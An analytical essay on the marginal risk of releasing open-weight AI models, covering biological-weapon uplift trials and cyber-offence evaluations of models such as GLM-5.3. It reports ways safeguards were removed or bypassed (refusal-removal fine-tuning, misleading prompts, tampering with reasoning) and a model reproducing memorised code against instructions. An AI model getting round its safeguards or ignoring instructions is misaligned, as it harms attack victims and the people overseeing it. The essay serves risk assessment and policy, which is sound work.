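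Getting values for the formula is much harder than multiplying them. An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task, and someone then has to judge how far this raises the chance of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts, as the formula does, by estimating the risk without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert reviewers. It then estimates what the models add. It also notes that a loss of human control over AI has no comparable baseline. The formula doesn't work without a baseline above zero. If nobody could carry out an attack without the model, b is zero and so is the answer, however powerful the model is, so an analyst has to estimate the new probability directly.

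### Small increases can add up

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten developers publish models one after another. Each model raises the yearly probability of an attack by a fifth, safeguards and defenders stop none of the increase, and an equivalent of each model would have appeared a month later. According to the formula, the first release adds less than 0.02% and the tenth less than 0.09%. A limit of 0.1% per release would therefore allow all ten, even though together they raise the yearly probability of an attack from 1% to 6.2%.

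The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly doesn't notice its water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects in particular to the "slippery slope" of judging each open-weight release by the one before. Percentages make the rise even harder to see, because each of the ten developers can report the same 20 percent increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

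By October 2025, companies had begun to use this kind of comparison in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published policies referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models, directly or by implication. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Under their policies, OpenAI and Anthropic could relax their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, though OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the competitor and to announce the change. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could end up setting the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety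 measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post about AI developers in general, rejects the idea of marginal risk as an excuse. Its author asks whether anyone would accept such reasoning from a laboratory whose poor security carried a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. In the comments, a reader objects that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should still be a substantial share of the total. The author responds by imagining three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The arithmetic supports the author. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent with all three developers and still 96 percent if one stops, so each could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

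These are good reasons not to use marginal risk alone, but it is still useful for estimating what difference a release would make. The remedy is to track total risk as well. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which one they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The 2025 safety report calls for companies or regulators to set a stable limit for tolerable risk before they assess marginal risk. In the example of the ten developers, a limit of 3% on the yearly probability would have stopped the releases after the sixth.

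A government also has reason to use a larger T than a single company would. A company may be right that its competitors will publish an equivalent within a month, but a rule that binds those competitors would delay them too. The length of that delay depends on how many capable developers are outside the government's reach.

### Whether an equivalent would have come out anyway

T can also mislead because one release may hasten the next. Other developers can build on the published weights or distill the model, and a company that was holding back may decide it no longer has a reason to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a circular justification, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Each could then defend a short T that their shared expectations had produced.

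To avoid this, a developer should estimate when an equivalent would appear if it withheld its own model, excluding any releases that its own would provoke. It should then add the risk from later models that would arrive sooner because of its release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing the model in the starting case causes a more dangerous model, with an uplift factor of 3, to become available three months early. If the other factors stay the same, those three months add a risk of 0.4%, twice the direct risk of 0.2%.

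The extra risk may not end when an equivalent comes out, either. Williams and colleagues list several conditions that must hold before a company can say that relaxing its safeguards makes no difference to misuse, including that attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions always hold. An attacker might stick with a famous model because they haven't heard that an obscure one is more helpful, or combine two models with different strengths. A careful estimate of T therefore covers the time until attackers could do as much without the released model.

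### What an average hides

The formula treats its factors as independent, but some of them are correlated. According to Tse and colleagues, removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Both u and s depend on the attacker. An amateur may gain a lot from a model but be unable to remove its safeguards, while a skilled team can remove them but needs less help.

Suppose amateurs and experts each account for half of the 1% baseline. The model would triple the amateurs' chance of an attack, but safeguards block 90% of that increase. It would raise the experts' chance by a tenth, and safeguards don't stop them. With d and T as in the starting case, calculating the two groups separately and adding the results gives 0.06%. Putting the average uplift and the average safeguard strength into the formula gives 0.23%, almost four times the correct figure. But if one expert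 posts a version without safeguards, the amateurs can download it, and the correct figure rises to 0.42%. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious.

The reply is to do a separate calculation for each kind of attacker and attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios including phishing, data theft and ransomware against small companies. It uses a Bayesian network, which lets the probability of each step depend on the steps before it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers commit in advance to how they will analyse a trial. They would describe the attacker's technical skill,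 knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, two developers could report different levels of risk simply because they had different attackers in mind.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. The formula counts an attack that kills ten people and one that kills a million as one serious attack each. Even if an analyst multiplies probability by deaths, a 0.2% chance of a million deaths becomes 2,000 expected deaths, which is neither of the possible outcomes. The historical record doesn't help much either. If the yearly probability of an attack were 1%, the chance of ten years without one would be 90%, and if it were 3%, the chance would still be 74%. A decade without an attack therefore does little to show which probability is right, which supports Özcan and colleagues' warning against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence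 of safety.

An analyst can respond by calculating the risk separately for each level of severity and giving a range instead of a single figure. If the baseline in the starting case could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the added risk runs from 0.02% to 1%. Someone who would accept an added risk of 0.1% can't decide without a better estimate of the baseline, which makes the baseline a crux for them. Better estimates won't fully settle how much weight to give the worst outcomes in the range, because that depends partly on a person's attitude to risk.

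## Whether open-weight models help people make biological weapons

Biological weapons are the hardest case for supporters of release, because a pandemic could kill millions of people. Researchers have tried three ways of measuring how much AI models help people make these weapons. They have given models written tests of biological knowledge, asked people to plan an attack with or without a model, and tested whether a model helps people do laboratory work. The laboratory studies come closest to a real attack, but they are slow and expensive, so there are dozens of written tests and only one large laboratory trial.

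### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In early 2025 OpenAI's closed model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, explains that such results make written tests less useful. While experts still outscored the models, a company could treat a poor score as a sign that its model would not help an attacker much. A high score doesn't establish that the model would help much, because an attacker must also get the right answer out of it, recognise that answer and act on it.

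Many tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one new model from the next. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that may matter more for real attacks.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants who could consult several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, according to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets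 that allowed a comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Releasing an open-weight model without refusals adds less if closed models already answer the same questions.

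### Plans for an attack

In the earliest experiments, researchers asked people to plan a biological attack. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students without scientific training do this using chatbots. Nobody did the task without a chatbot, so the experiment could not show how much the chatbots helped.

Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Participants at a hackathon openly pretended that they wanted to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and asked two versions of the model how to do it. The original version usually refused. A version retrained to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the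 ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however well developers had protected the models. But the experiment did not include the comparison with the web that Kapoor and colleagues ask for, so it showed only that retraining could remove refusals.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2024 study in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned teams, totalling 45 people, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not write significantly better plans. However, RAND scored teams rather than individuals, so it had far fewer than 45 results to compare and could have detected only a large difference. The teams also struggled with models that refused to help, and someone with the weights can remove those refusals.

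OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists among them had a research version that was less likely to refuse. Biologists with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison was between only about 25 people with the model and 25 without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

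Anthropic's trials of later models found larger effects. In 2025 it asked small groups of novices to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 both provided notable uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic reported that year that the best novice plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Biologists with doctorates later scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, biologists earned 64% of the marks with a model and 37% without one, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

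Anthropic has a stake in these results, since evidence of danger supports its case for mandatory testing. Because of the same evidence, Anthropic also had to add protections to its own products. These protections are costly to build and sometimes annoy legitimate scientists.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) draws on planning trials to warn that people with modest scientific backgrounds can write much stronger plans with a leading model. The trials do show this, but graders can only estimate whether a plan would work, and someone carrying it out would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

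### The large laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biological work, tested practical skill directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its study of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

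The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions. All the models were closed, but Active Site used them without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so they are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

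Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with anything from models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to models raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

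Models seemed to help with parts of the work. Among people with models, 68.8% grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among those who attended nearly every session. Active Site tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the completion rate was higher among people with models for 21 of those steps. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison.

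The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single process. It was harder in that a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, which approved publication, but funders had no authority over the design.

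### Why high scores did not produce success in the laboratory

Experts write most biology test questions in precise technical language. A beginner doesn't know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap between the test scores and the laboratory results. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

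Some of the skills, such as recognizing healthy cells or handling them without contaminating them, are also hard to learn from text. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models could inspect photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded one. More practice with the models might not have closed the gap, since the people who used them most were no better at growing cells.

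A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio points to a simpler cause, that the models often gave bad advice. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of people who had tried to assemble pieces of DNA. In the original records, 56 people with models had requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56, so a lack of manual skill explains fewer of the failures than the original records suggested.

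The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Still, choosing the materials was a computer task. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half the novices without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But only one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks, so someone who can do each step separately may still be far from completing the whole sequence.

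### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much an attacker could do with it if they had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. It then trained the model to search the web and to answer questions from several biology datasets, including one that required finding errors OpenAI had planted in laboratory instructions.

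The altered model did much better on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, it narrowly beat o3 on one and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.

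OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It fine-tuned gpt-oss to cause harm and gave it a browser, but tested the others mostly as their developers had released them. OpenAI acknowledges that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. The comparison therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little.

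The comparison has other weaknesses that do not favour that conclusion. OpenAI emphasised that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. This was true of the released version, tested without a browser, but an attacker would use the altered version, which was generally the most capable open-weight model tested. To conclude that it added little, one must assume that rival models would have caught up after the same harmful training, and OpenAI didn't check this. OpenAI also compared only test scores, although a model that is easier to run or fine-tune could help attackers more than an equally knowledgeable one. It also had a stake in the result, because it wanted to release the model.

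The test is therefore fairly good evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with open-weight models in August 2025, but it does not show how dangerous those models already were. OpenAI used o3 as a reassuring reference point because, by its own assessment, o3 would not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched weeks before gpt-oss. OpenAI also warned that small increases from successive releases could add up.

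Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost four months after Active Site's trial ended. So anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable than any the novices used.

GLM-5.2 also answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Both groups tested the model with whatever safeguards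 Z.ai had built into it.

### What experts expect

Test scores and laboratory results still have to be turned into an estimate of how likely an attack is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the most ambitious attempt, published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). It asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

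In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, it already could.

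The institute also asked about a more alarming case, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, but lowered it to 0.4% if governments and companies took two sets of precautions: keeping the most advanced models closed and protected against jailbreaking, and requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. By these estimates, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

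That estimate assumes closed weights, so it doesn't measure how much DNA screening would help once a dangerous model was public. Screening would matter more in that case, because an attacker can't remove it by fine-tuning the model. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense considers the current approach, which compares orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, increasingly inadequate. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends a legal requirement to screen all but the shortest sequences, including orders from private companies.

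Active Site's trial provided a rare check on this kind of expert judgment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of participants would complete the three core tasks.

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
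| All 77 respondents, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the work best. Experts had been slow to expect high test scores and had also expected success in the laboratory too soon, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on their estimates of the risk of an epidemic. The respondents did not treat the trial as decisive. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

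Parry and colleagues also asked about a more worrying result. If a future trial found that 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk, making u in the formula about 2, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

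### What is settled, and the trial that would settle more

Language models can answer difficult virology questions, and they help people write better answers and plans. It is fairly clear that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virus builders within eight weeks, and Active Site's estimates make it unlikely that they much more than doubled the success rate at a typical task. Nobody has shown that these limits also hold for the open-weight models of late 2026. The respondents to Parry and colleagues' second survey disagree with SecureBio about what a new trial would find. The respondents expected only 7% of people with models to succeed if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

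There is even less evidence on skilled people. In the OpenAI trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, and someone who already has laboratory skills may need only the knowledge that a model can supply. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked conversations with scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. Anthropic could block them because Claude's weights are closed. James Zhang notes that the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. These are warnings about what might happen, and no published trial has measured how much a model improves an expert's laboratory work.

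A more informative trial would divide participants into three groups. One would have only the internet, another would also have a leading closed model with its normal safeguards, and the third would instead have the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed and good software tools added. Comparing the second and third groups would measure what the release adds, which Active Site's design could not do. Each group would include both novices and people with laboratory training, and those given a model would practise with it beforehand. Participants would carry a harmless virus through the whole process instead of doing separate tasks.

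Researchers would also need many more participants. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Trials with experts would be more difficult, because fewer experts are available and success is harder to define when the work is new.

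METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This works for closed models because their developers can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a serious risk. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before release, but four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial.

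## Whether open-weight models add to cyberattacks

Criminals and governments break into computers every day, so researchers can study real attacks instead of relying on tests and expert opinion, as they must for biological attacks, which are rare. People arguing about open weights often treat three claims as one: that a model can carry out attacks in tests, that attackers use it, and that it has made attacks more frequent or damaging. Only the third would establish a marginal risk. By late 2026, there was strong evidence that open-weight models can carry out attacks, some evidence that attackers use them, and almost none on whether attacks had increased as a result.

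### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.3

Most of the recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. The company trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights until 28 August, while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

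A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Someone who repairs software mainly needs to find vulnerabilities, while an intruder needs a working exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this difference is partly why Anthropic restricted access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model could find complex flaws, but Anthropic worried more that it could combine them into a complete attack.

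Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) takes from the documentation published with the weights, show a similar jump.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

GLM-5.3 was modestly better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but its scores for exploiting them more than doubled on one test and more than tripled on the other. Z.ai wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain". On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it was behind both at building exploits.

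Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This is similar to the developer's result, but a government agency with no competing product has less reason than a developer to publish flattering scores.

### Tests by Anthropic and CAISI

Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), was published on 29 September and concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the detailed results. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small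 could easily be due to chance.

ExploitBench divides the work into milestones, as CAISI explains in its assessment of Kimi K3, which scored 32%. A model can presumably earn a fairly high score by getting most of the way through many tasks, even if it seldom finishes one. This could explain the gap between a 12% success rate and Z.ai's score of 54.4 on the same benchmark.

Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark based on open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did.

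In a more realistic test, a security expert at Anthropic spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic said it had reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. The research group Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to build a page that did the same to Firefox users. These results are better evidence of ability than the benchmark scores, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem nobody had solved. But both involved skilled people, so they don't show what a beginner could do.

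Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for mandatory testing of open models, so it gains if customers and governments consider GLM-5.3 dangerous. It also chose the comparison models and designed some of the tasks. But it had little commercial reason to announce that a free model almost matched one of its most closely guarded products.

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. As Fasano and colleagues note, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. According to Blanco, it also put the model about four months behind the best American ones. That gap fits Anthropic's results, since the company had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Barry estimates a somewhat longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from Epoch AI. CAISI isn't disinterested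 either, because it belongs to a government that has considered restricting Chinese models, but it doesn't sell a rival model.

### Irregular's simulated networks

A real intruder usually has to get into a network, move from one machine to another and find something worth taking, which takes more than exploiting one program. The security company Irregular, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, measures how well models can do this using simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 attempted 13 of these scenarios, refused none and completed three at least once. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though closed models had made similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

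The model therefore never completed ten of the 13 scenarios, and "at least once" does not specify how often it completed the other three. A low success rate may not matter to a criminal who can attack thousands of organisations automatically and needs to breach only a few. It matters more to a spy with one target, because each failed attempt gives the target a chance to notice.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed, so part of the score reflected memory rather than skill at finding flaws. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory. This is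 a reason to be careful with any benchmark that uses public code, but it doesn't undermine the three completed network attacks, which were part of a different test.

GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had told it not to. Irregular presented this as a warning to organisations planning to give the model access to their systems. It is also a drawback for attackers, because an agent that ignores its instructions might do something conspicuous when it is supposed to stay hidden in a network.

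### How easily GLM-5.3 agrees to help

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is certain to be included when someone downloads the weights.

Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways of getting round GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. A misleading request worked 64% of the time, tampering with the start of the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. Altering the weights this way cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time on its first try, but an attacker might not have to pay that, because several developers posted altered versions within days of the release.

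None of the three worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, since outsiders can't alter weights they don't have. The simulations also did not run any code, so they measured whether GLM-5.3 would help, not whether its help would have worked. The exploit tests are the relevant evidence for that. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help develop exploits.

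The tests support Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3 gives malicious people abilities they could not previously download. They don't show how much those abilities add for someone who already had other ways of getting help. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that by June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. An attacker who could trick GPT-5.5 into helping would gain less from GLM-5.3 than one whose accounts OpenAI kept closing.

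### What attackers are known to have used

Investigators have found attackers using an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. After infecting a computer, the program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for collecting information. It accessed the model through a service run by Hugging Face rather than a private copy, so the attackers gave up some of the secrecy that makes open weights attractive to criminals.

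A month later the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. The program, PromptLock, turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study. It showed that such software was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

Just after GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported new concern among security researchers that advanced hacking abilities were becoming much cheaper and easier to get. The model rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. Criminals therefore have a reason to use it, but this isn't evidence that they have done so.

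The best-documented cyberattack campaign using AI relied on a closed model. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Some of the login details that Claude reported obtaining did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

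Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The attackers ran a largely automated espionage campaign without needing open weights, and Claude's safeguards at the time did not stop them from starting. But Anthropic was able to end the group's access and tell the victims because the requests passed through its servers. If the group had run a model on its own machines, nobody outside the group would have had records of those requests. The group might also have worked more slowly or less successfully, since the open-weight models of September 2025 were much weaker than GLM-5.3.

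An investigator who finds signs of an AI agent also has to distinguish the model from the software around it. An agent consists of a model and a program that gives the model tasks and carries out its commands. Anyone can connect a free, open-source program of this kind to a closed model, so an attack that uses open-source agent software does not necessarily involve an open-weight model.

Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 and its successors could help cybercriminals with more than malware. Cybercrime relies on many specialists, including people who sell access to networks they have broken into, people who move money and people who trade in attack tools. In his view, most cybercrime doesn't depend on any one task that a model might speed up, so a model that only writes exploits would relieve one shortage among many. He expects agents to have a larger effect because they could help with several tasks,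 and one person could supervise a whole team of them. The known cases don't yet confirm this forecast for privately run models.

### Did attacks increase after the release?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some people expected terrible consequences if criminals got a model like it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said this would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos" if attackers had new exploits for nearly all software.

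*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects these predictions and compares them with events. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who generally favours open models, had made his own case in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on 6 October, 39 days after the release of GLM-5.3. He argued that the model had reached the level of ability people had feared in Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more attacks by speeding up existing trends, but not to a sudden leap in danger.

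Later that month, companies disclosed a series of critical software flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that many programmers use to store and manage code. People began to call the month "Black October". Reports of hacking also increased, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models, and why cybersecurity experts discussed the events so differently from AI experts.

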